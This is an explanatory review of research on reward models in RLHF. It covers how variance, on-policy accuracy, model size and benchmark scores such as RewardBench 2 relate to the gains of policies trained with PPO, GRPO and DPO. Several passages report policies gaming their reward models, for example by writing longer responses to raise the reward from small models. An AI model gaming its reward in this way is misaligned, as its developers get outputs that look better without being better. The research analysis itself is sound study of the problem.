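| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs. The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is generally harmful, because they are based on only six rewards (excluding the ground truth), and one of these is the artificial reward with perfect accuracy and very low variance. With six rewards, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

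Across the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so comparing those models can't show which of the two helps the policy. The artificial reward separates the two properties, but it is an extreme case.

### Results from the repeated experiments

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B in three versions. The correlation between variance and ground-truth gain fell to 0.41 with the original design, 0.26 with SFT on UltraFeedback, and 0.39 with a different reward model as the ground truth. The combined measure had correlations of 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73, respectively. Variance was less informative after SFT on UltraFeedback partly because all five trained reward models then had similar variance.

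The gains appear only in graphs, but in each setup only one ordering of them fits the published rank correlations. The percentages in the table are the share of on-policy pairs used to train the reward model.

| Setup | Ground-truth gain after one epoch, highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, low-variance, 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 75%, 25%, 50%, 100%, low-variance, 0% |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 75%, 100%, 50%, 25%, low-variance, 0% |
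| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 100%, 75%, low-variance, 25%, 50%, 0% |

The reward model trained only on off-policy pairs came last in all four setups. It had the lowest on-policy accuracy of the five trained reward models but the highest off-policy accuracy, so choosing among them by accuracy on other models' responses would have selected the worst one each time.

Low variance cannot fully explain this result. After SFT on UltraFeedback, this reward model had the second-highest variance of the six, at 0.746, but its accuracy on the policy's own responses (on-policy accuracy) was only 56.7 percent. The accurate reward with a variance of 0.162 still led to a larger gain, so on-policy accuracy mattered more than variance in this case.

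The ground-truth reward also had lower variance than any of the five trained reward models in the main experiment. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. A comparison after one epoch therefore favors rewards that produce fast learning. Later comparisons favor accurate rewards, because the gains from proxies level off sooner and can reverse.

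Accurate rewards also tended to produce a given improvement with less KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who limits this divergence could therefore prefer an accurate reward, even if training takes longer.

### Why the two studies disagree about on-policy responses

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses predicted results about as well as on-policy accuracy, but it was misleading in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably comes from how each study made its reward models worse. Flipping labels at random weakens what a reward model learns about all kinds of responses, so a model that does badly on one set will usually do badly on another. Changing the source of the training pairs can raise accuracy on one set while lowering it on the other.

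Public reward models differ in their training data as well as in the quality of their labels, so they are more like the second case. Wen and colleagues found some support for this in an additional best-of-N experiment. Accuracy was a much poorer guide for reward models trained on different amounts of the data than for those trained on the same data but started from language models of different sizes. They note that the first group were very similar in accuracy, which would also lower the correlation.

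Even on-policy data becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives inconsistent estimates for later versions of the policy. Its method periodically retrains the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarization and chatbot training without new labels. The method requires the starting policy's probability of producing each response, so it does not directly apply to pairs from unknown models.

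### The best reward model changes with the policy

Razin and colleagues also used RLOO to train six policies with the four public reward models from their GRPO runs. The table shows how much the ground-truth reward rose.

| Policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B after SFT | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B after SFT | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
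| Llama-3.2-1B after SFT | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Three different reward models produced the largest gain for at least one policy, though some of the margins, including the one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are too small to mean much. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B after SFT, but with GRPO it was the worst of the four for the same policy. The ranking of reward models can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the policy.

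On-policy accuracy still helped predict the gains. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest on-policy accuracy for every policy, and its gain ranked last for four of them and third for the other two. A reward model with the highest or joint-highest on-policy accuracy produced the largest gain for four of the six policies. By contrast, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest off-policy accuracy throughout but produced the largest gain for only one policy.

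Shang and colleagues ran a larger test, training four policies with each of 13 public reward models. They measured each reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback response pairs for prompts used in training, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. The accuracies ranged only from 77.8 to 86.4 percent. The first two columns of figures below are derived from their published scores.

| Policy | Rank correlation between accuracy and gain | Gain lost by choosing the most accurate model instead of the best | Change in ground-truth reward with internlm2-1.8b |
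|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 26% | +0.220 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 18% | −1.945 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | 16% | +0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 3% | −0.969 |

The last column shows that a reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. The reward model internlm2-1.8b, with an accuracy of 82.8 percent, produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo but severely damaged two other policies. When a GPT model compared responses from before and after training, the trained OLMo policy won 62.8 percent of the time, while the trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won only 0.9 percent. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses could not have predicted this difference, because that accuracy was the same for every policy.

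The choice of ground truth also affects how well accuracy appears to predict gain. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the ground truth. In their published scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain rises from −0.11 to about 0.76. Five of the 13 reward models belonged to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the ground truth, and they produced the five largest gains. Reward models from one series are likely to share preferences and errors, so accuracy may predict gain unusually well when some of the reward models are closely related to the ground truth.

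### Is moderate accuracy best?

These experiments do not support a general rule that moderate accuracy is best. In the study by Wen and colleagues, gains tended to rise with accuracy. Among the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues tested, those with moderate accuracy were not consistently the best either. The second most accurate reward model ranked first for three policies but eleventh for OLMo. The least accurate ranked second or third for three policies and twelfth for Qwen.

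A moderately accurate reward model can sometimes be the best choice. In the main experiment of Razin and colleagues, the reward model that produced the best language model after one epoch ranked third of the five trained reward models in on-policy accuracy and second in off-policy accuracy. It had the highest average of the two, but would look only moderately accurate if tested on just one kind of response.

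The claim that accuracy is not sufficient has much better support, at least for policy-gradient training. It holds in simulations with different policies, ground truths and ways of producing reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested larger reward models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

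Reward-model accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts RLHF results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-N results, while RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed about equally well when selecting responses from a 1-billion-parameter policy, but when used to train the policy with PPO, two of the three soon made it worse through reward hacking.

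## Swapping small and large reward models in full training pipelines

InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model improved a policy about 29 times its size, but that result doesn't show how much more a larger reward model would have helped. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that the InstructGPT paper and one other had already reported little benefit from much larger reward models. They believed theirs was the first study to test this by measuring the trained policies on a range of benchmarks.

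The table compares the results of training the same policy with a small and a large reward model (B stands for billion parameters). The first two policies are from Ivison and colleagues, and the GLM-4 policy is from Hou and colleagues. The last policy answers questions about images and comes from *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a paper on teaching such models when to use tools. The three papers use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only between rows from the same paper.

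| Policy | Reward models | Score before training | Score with the small one | Score with the large one | Share of the large one's gain that the small one achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 13B | 13B, 70B | 56.8 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 90% |
| Llama 3 after SFT, 8B | 8B, 70B | 61.3 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 80% |
| GLM-4, 9B, 4 samples per prompt | 9B, 32B | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 57% |
| GLM-4, 9B, 16 samples per prompt | 9B, 32B | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 79% |
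| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 7B, 72B | 69.1 | 80.1 | 90.1 | 52% |

The small reward model always achieved at least half of the gain. But in every row it was as large as the policy, so these experiments provide little evidence about reward models much smaller than the policy, like InstructGPT's.

The last row shows the largest benefit from size. Its scores come from V*, a test of finding small details in high-resolution images, and its reward models were general-purpose Qwen2.5 language models. Those of intermediate size achieved most of the full gain, 80 percent with 14 billion parameters and 90 percent with 32 billion. According to *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, smaller reward models give noisier rewards, which makes it harder for the policy to distinguish slightly better reasoning from slightly worse.

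### A 70-billion-parameter reward model for a 13-billion-parameter policy

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the same 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, then used each to fine-tune their Tülu 2 policy with PPO. Their overall score averages six categories, including reasoning, coding and truthfulness. The policy scored 56.8 before preference training, 61.0 after DPO on the same pairs, 62.2 after PPO with the smaller reward model, and 62.8 after PPO with the larger one. Switching from DPO to PPO with the smaller reward model therefore gained 1.2 points, twice the 0.6 points gained by making the reward model about five times as large.

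The last 0.6 points could be mostly noise. Ivison and colleagues report both 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same setup with the smaller reward model, a difference of 0.5 points.

The improvement is more convincing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the score rose from 53.0 to 58.0. That gain alone adds about 0.4 points to the overall average. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares chat responses, the policy's win rate rose only from 26.1 to 26.7 percent.

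The two runs also used different KL penalties, 0.05 for the small reward model and 0.0325 for the large one. In earlier tests, weakening the penalty had hurt policies trained with the small reward model but helped those trained with the large one. The comparison is fair in that each reward model had a suitable penalty, but some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from its starting model. A larger reward model may also be easier to tune.

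The larger reward model had less of an overall advantage when the training data was more varied. When Ivison and colleagues trained both reward models on 260,000 pairs from six datasets, the resulting policies scored 61.6 and 61.8, slightly lower than with UltraFeedback alone. This fits the finding in *RewardBench 2* that PPO results level off once reward models are reasonably good. On AlpacaEval 2, however, size mattered more with the varied data. The policy's win rate was 25.7 percent with the small reward model and 31.6 percent with the large one.

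With Llama 3, the large reward model raised the overall score by 0.9 points. Reasoning improved from 58.6 to 60.8 with the large reward model but fell to 57.0 with the small one. Training with the large one also led to a truthfulness score 3.2 points higher, but scores on coding and factual knowledge were each about a point lower.

### Why best-of-N gains shrink after training

Before running PPO, Ivison and colleagues used each reward model to select from 16 responses by the starting policy. The small reward model improved the average score by 5.8 points and the large one by 10.3. Most of this difference disappeared after PPO training, but how much varied by task. The table compares GSM8K with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The PPO scores for BIG-Bench Hard are derived from the published averages.

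| Benchmark | Starting policy | Best-of-16, 13B | Best-of-16, 70B | PPO, 13B | PPO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 51.0 | 49.8 |

On GSM8K, the large reward model's lead shrank only from 6.5 points to 5.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, the large model went from almost 10 points ahead to about 1 point behind.

It is easier to benefit from a good reward model with best-of-16 than with PPO, because the reward model chooses among answers to each test question. Suppose a policy solves a certain problem 10 percent of the time. Sixteen independent attempts include at least one correct answer 81 percent of the time, and a perfect reward model would always pick it. A policy trained with PPO gets one attempt, so to do as well it must learn, from other questions, to solve the problem 81 percent of the time. The PPO runs used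 general prompts from UltraFeedback, and training on them may have done little to improve the policy on the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard.

PPO training is also a harder test of the reward model than best-of-16, because it can make the language model produce overrated responses far more often. The larger reward model chooses better among ordinary responses, but that advantage may not extend to overrated ones.

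Part of the apparent loss comes from how Ivison and colleagues measured performance. Their best-of-16 average covers eight benchmarks that require long answers, while the PPO average covers eleven and includes factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changed. In the coding tests, the one program that the reward model chose had to work for best-of-16, but a PPO policy passed if any of ten programs worked, so it got little credit for writing working programs more consistently. Both averages use the same two reasoning benchmarks, so the reasoning scores can be compared directly. On those, the larger reward model's lead fell from 8.2 points with best-of-16 to 1.9 with PPO.

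Hou and colleagues also found that PPO gains were much smaller than best-of-N gains on reasoning tasks. In their experiments, the larger reward model was consistently better for reasoning only when the policy sampled more than two responses per prompt. Ivison and colleagues sampled only one, which gives PPO no direct comparison between answers to the same question, so their policy may not have benefited fully from the larger model's finer distinctions.

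### Better reasoning, but not always better conversation

Hou and colleagues isolated the effect of reward model size fairly well, because they trained their 9- and 32-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with only minor changes in settings. About 40 percent of the data was general chat, and the rest was math and code. For problems with a definite answer, the reward models learned to predict whether a response was correct, rather than which of two responses people preferred.

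With four samples per prompt, PPO raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 45.6 to 47.6 with the small reward model and to 49.2 with the large one. With 16 samples, the scores were 48.5 and 49.6. Using 16 samples with the small reward model therefore made up more than half of its 1.6-point disadvantage at four samples. This probably takes a lot of extra compute, because the policy has to generate and learn from four times as many responses. GRPO gave similar results.

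The larger reward model had disadvantages too. With PPO and 16 samples, the policy's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 69.4 with the larger reward model, but only to 71.1 with the small one. The policy trained with the small reward model also did clearly better on AlignBench, a benchmark of how well responses suit users, from which the researchers had removed the math and reasoning questions.

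Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted to noise in the preference data. This is plausible, since people disagree about which chat response is better but not about whether a math answer is right. But they did not test this explanation, and larger reward models did improve conversation and storytelling in other experiments.

### Larger policies may gain less

The 32-billion-parameter reward model improved scores on three reasoning benchmarks by an average of 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy, which is about six times the reward model's size.

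This does not necessarily mean that the reward model was too weak for the larger policy. The gains also declined with policy size when Hou and colleagues used a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Larger policies usually start with higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement.

The decline does not appear on every task. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using one reward model per task for all three. The share of harmless responses rose by 30 percentage points for the smallest policy and 21 for the largest, but all three ended near the maximum, at 96 to 97 percent. In summarizing Reddit posts, the medium-sized policy gained most. In operating a phone, training raised the accuracy of the two larger policies by 3.9 points each but cut that of the smallest from 24.3 to 11.7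 percent.

### How a small reward model can reward length

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same GRPO recipe. After a statistical correction for style, the policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

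The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model looked much better before the correction than after it. During training, it earned higher rewards by writing longer responses. Response length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers concluded that smaller reward models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. An uncorrected benchmark could therefore hide much of the benefit of a larger reward model, because the benchmark's judge may also give long responses higher scores.

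On AIME 2025, a difficult high-school math competition, the 72-billion-parameter reward model also led to a score about 3 points higher than the smallest one did. On programming benchmarks, the results differed by less than a point.

The gain in math is surprising because the training prompts contained no math and the reward model scored only the policy's final answer, not the reasoning before it. The larger reward model may have improved math by reducing repetition. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that this stage of training generally made responses less wordy, which helps a policy finish its reasoning within the length limit.

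### Stabilizing training with a small reward model

Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse early. The researchers used three techniques to prevent this:

- **A KL penalty** keeps the policy close to its starting point.
- **Equal weight for each response** limits the influence of long responses. If every token counts equally, a 9,000-token response has nine times as much influence as a 1,000-token one. Averaging within each response first gives both the same weight.
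- **Bounded rewards** limit the effect of extreme scores. The method standardizes the scores within each group of responses and applies the tanh function, which keeps every result between −1 and 1. A response 2.5 standard deviations above the average then counts only 1.3 times as much as a response 1 standard deviation above it.

The table shows the best checkpoint before collapse in each run with the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

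| Techniques | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty and equal weight | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Together, the second and third techniques extended useful training from 350 to 950 steps. But bounded rewards, which stabilize training without correcting the reward model's preferences, raised only the uncorrected ArenaHard score. The corrected score fell slightly and the math score fell by 2 points, so the last 400 steps may have improved the policy's style more than its answers.

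With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, these techniques were unnecessary. A policy trained without them scored 91.0 on ArenaHard and 75.0 on AIME 2025, while one trained with all three scored 90.0 and 73.8. This test used a much stronger 8-billion-parameter policy, so the greater stability may not come entirely from the reward model.

### Unfamiliar prompts

A reward model's scores can also be unreliable when the training prompts differ from those in its preference data. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training policies on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: the GSM8K training set, varied math questions, or UltraFeedback.

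The 70-billion-parameter reward models worked well with the GSM8K prompts, and the best policy scored 62 percent on the GSM8K test, up from 46. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with both the GSM8K prompts and the more varied math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Using a larger reward model only partly solved this problem, since the 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback also did poorly with the varied math prompts.

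Adding math and coding prompts to a larger general set lowered the Tülu 2 policy's overall score by 0.3 points with the small reward model and 0.4 with the large one. The mixed prompts lowered the Llama 3 policy's score much more with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, from 65.8 to 58.9, which is below the 61.3 it had before PPO. A collapse in that one run could explain such a large drop, but a large reward model evidently does not guarantee a good result.

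*Nemotron-Cascade* also found that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. It therefore took its prompts from the reward model's own preference data and left out math and competitive programming. In early experiments, including math prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points.

### Larger judges that write their verdicts

Raychev and colleagues trained their storytelling policies with generative judges, which write a verdict instead of calculating a score. Unlike the reward models in the first table, some of these judges were much smaller than the policy.

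In the formula used to summarize these results, the policy's Elo rating rises by a fixed amount each time the judge or the policy doubles in size. For judges that gave only a verdict, doubling the judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's size added 176. By this formula, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge would beat one trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge about nine times out of ten. The formula is based on 16 single runs scored by a learned judge, so it is a rough guide and may not apply to other tasks.

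When judges reasoned before giving a verdict, pairing a smaller policy with a larger judge could work better than the reverse. A 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge was rated 1488, compared with 1402 when the sizes were swapped. When judges gave only a verdict, the larger policy with the smaller judge did better.

A larger judge may have helped partly by providing more training data. The judge compared each pair of stories twice, once in each order, and only pairs with consistent verdicts went into training. A less consistent judge therefore leaves the policy with fewer pairs to learn from.

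*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger generative judge, with 235 billion parameters, to train a 30-billion-parameter policy that activates only 3 billion parameters per token. The judge compared every pair among 16 responses to each prompt, for a total of 120 comparisons. With 128 prompts per step, it had to write 15,360 comparisons, while an ordinary reward model would compute 2,048 scores.

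The researchers did not report training the same policy with a smaller judge, so this work does not show how much the judge's size contributed. Even with such a large judge, they used a KL penalty to preserve the policy's other abilities and adjusted the rewards in favor of shorter responses to limit growth in length. They also stopped training after about 30 steps. A developer may therefore want these measures even with a reliable judge.

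### Where size pays

A larger reward model helps most clearly in math, but developers can often check math answers with a program instead. *Nemotron-Cascade* did this in a separate stage of training, on the grounds that such checks are more reliable than its 72-billion-parameter reward model. The case for a large reward model therefore depends more on tasks that no program can check, and there the evidence is mixed. A larger reward model clearly improved results on ArenaHard and in storytelling but worsened them on AlignBench. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was large or negligible depending on the reward models' training data.

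The benefit of a larger reward model also has to justify the extra memory and running time. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen 70-billion-parameter reward model takes up about 140 GB of memory, compared with 26 GB for a 13-billion-parameter one. The extra running time may be modest if generation is slow. In the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, generating responses took more than 95 percent of the time. Generating them in larger batches cut training time from 60 hours to 12, which would make a reward model's running time matter more. The faster method also lowered the policy's average score by 0.6 points, as much as the 70-billion-parameter reward model had added.

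LoRA can reduce the memory needed to train a large reward model by freezing the network and training small additional matrices. Sidahmed and colleagues found that reward models trained this way were about as accurate as models with all their weights trained, but needed 43 to 74 percent as much peak memory during training. LoRA does not reduce the computing resources needed for scoring, because the finished reward model is as large as before.

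The benefit of a larger reward model also varied with the task. On Reddit summaries, the accuracy of the fully trained reward models rose from 75.4 percent for the smallest to 78.1 for the medium-sized one and 78.7 for the largest. On phone operation, it rose from 84.4 to 88.6 and then 93.1 percent, so the largest model was still 4.5 points ahead of the medium-sized one. The experiments included no policies trained with these different reward models, so the effect on a policy remains unknown.

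A developer may also be able to train one policy with a large judge and then use that policy to teach another. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues did this with a policy trained by their large judge, which became one of the student's three teachers. The student generated its own responses and learned from the probabilities its teachers assigned to each token. After 52 steps, it scored 85.5 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts and 71.0 on creative writing. Training directly with the judge gave 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 steps. The other two teachers may account for some of the student's advantage, but this stage of its training did not require the judge to compare any responses.

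## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model's quality

Most developers can't afford to train a policy with every candidate reward model, so they usually rely on benchmark scores. Running *RewardBench 2*, for example, takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. For training, they help rule out very bad reward models but are a poor guide to choosing among good ones.

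### What a benchmark measures

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses for which the better response is known. The usual score is the share of prompts on which the reward model rates that response highest.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, math, safety, following precise instructions, staying on the question, and "ties". Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right answers. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

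*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how easily style misleads reward models. It includes a short version of each response, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting. The reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right response 89.0 percent of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6 percent of the time when the wrong one did, which is worse than chance.

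### Choosing among 16 responses

*RewardBench 2* compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their performance in best-of-16 sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, including math, programming and factual questions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

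Reward models' benchmark scores should correlate highly with their performance in best-of-N sampling, because the two tasks are nearly the same. In both, the reward model picks the best of a few responses, and no model learns to exploit its mistakes. Some newer benchmarks also use best-of-N sampling to check their rankings. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), for instance, compares the benchmark ranking of 20 reward models with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling.

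The figure of 0.87 also depends on the policy being fairly weak. The researchers tried generating the responses with stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses were then correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less.

The correlation is also lower among reward models of similar quality. Suppose a developer considers only reward models whose scores are spread a fraction u as widely as in the full set. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of r becomes:

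r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.87 and u = ¼, the result is 0.40. A benchmark can therefore separate good reward models from bad ones but still be unreliable for picking the best of the top five.

### Seventeen policies trained with PPO

The same researchers used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

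| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on a Tülu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |

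The nine well-matched reward models all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO model, even though their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Two of the nine shared a base model, training data and settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point spread among the policies could be noise.

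The benchmark does predict training results for the reward models trained on flipped preferences. The one that scored 21.9, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, barely changed the policy's performance. The one that scored 6.1 chose bad responses far more often than guessing would, and its policy lost 16 points.

PPO results probably level off because something other than the reward model limits them, such as the training prompts, the KL penalty or the policy's own abilities. Once a reward model can recognize the differences that commonly occur among the policy's responses, detecting subtler errors may add little. The reported results also include only the best checkpoint across several settings for each reward model, which hides any damage later in training and any extra tuning a weak reward model needed.

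Leaving out a few reward models changes the apparent value of the benchmark completely. The correlations below come from the published scores.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the one that scored 6.1 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without all three trained on flipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine well-matched ones | 0.72 | −0.25 |

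A single deliberately bad reward model accounts for most of the positive correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of policies trained with PPO. Among the 14 reward models that someone might use in practice, higher scores went with *worse* policies, because the highest scorers were built on a different model from the policy. Another benchmark would have given much the same result, since scores on four others had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on this one across the 17 reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily mean a better policy.

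### The effect of a shared base model

Some of the 17 reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes, and differed only in the language model the researchers built them on.

| Training data | Base model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu pairs | Tülu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | 60.0 and 59.1 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Tülu pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
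| Tülu and Skywork pairs | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu and Skywork pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | 72.9 and 71.9 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

With either set of pairs, the reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT, the policy's own starting point, raised the score by 6.3 points. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it by 0.4 and 1.7 points, although they were better at picking the best of 16 responses. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the gap. The gap persisted when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

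The cause is uncertain. The researchers compared how reward models ranked the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each type slightly favored text from its own base model or that model's close relatives. This preference could affect training if some of a policy's responses resemble Llama's more than others do, because PPO could then reward that resemblance instead of quality. If the preference added the same bonus to all of the policy's responses, it would cancel out. PPO's critic may also contribute if it starts from the reward model, because a critic built on a different base model from the policy's could be worse at predicting the policy's rewards.

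Reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs also did somewhat worse than the well-matched ones. *RewardBench 2* attributes this to a mismatch between their training prompts and those used for PPO. The responses may matter too, because Tülu 3 8B SFT itself generated some of the responses in the Tülu pairs. Adding the Tülu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised the PPO result from 58.5 to 60.4.

### Nine policies ranked by people

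Most of these studies use automatic tests or a learned judge to rate the trained policies. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models chose among them. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of the same language model on each reward model's choices. They then entered the copies in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compared pairs of anonymous responses and cast 12,190 votes.

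The table shows the resulting Arena Scores, which have a margin of error of about 10 points. It also shows two measures on difficult prompts from the researchers' benchmark. Accuracy is the share of response pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human choice. Rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's overall ranking of 20 language models matches the human ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena Score of the policy |
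|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
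| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The reward model's size predicted the policy's quality poorly. The 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the lowest-rated policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 20-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter Athene model led the 8-billion-parameter version by only 7 points, which is within the margin of error. The best policy's lead of 38 points over the starting policy corresponds to winning about 55 percent of comparisons. A reward model also did not have to share the policy's base model. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is not a Llama model, raised its Llama policy's score by 26 points.

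Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted these results, while rank correlation predicted almost nothing. In the table, their correlations with the Arena Score are 0.71 and −0.05. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model shows why the two measures can differ so much. It ranked the 20 language models almost as people did, because its mistakes on individual responses largely averaged out. But DPO learns from individual pairs, and on those Skywork agreed with people only 57 percent of the time.

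Accuracy may have been a better predictor here than in the PPO experiments because each reward model chose only once, from a fixed set of the policy's own responses. The policy could not find further responses that the reward model overrated.

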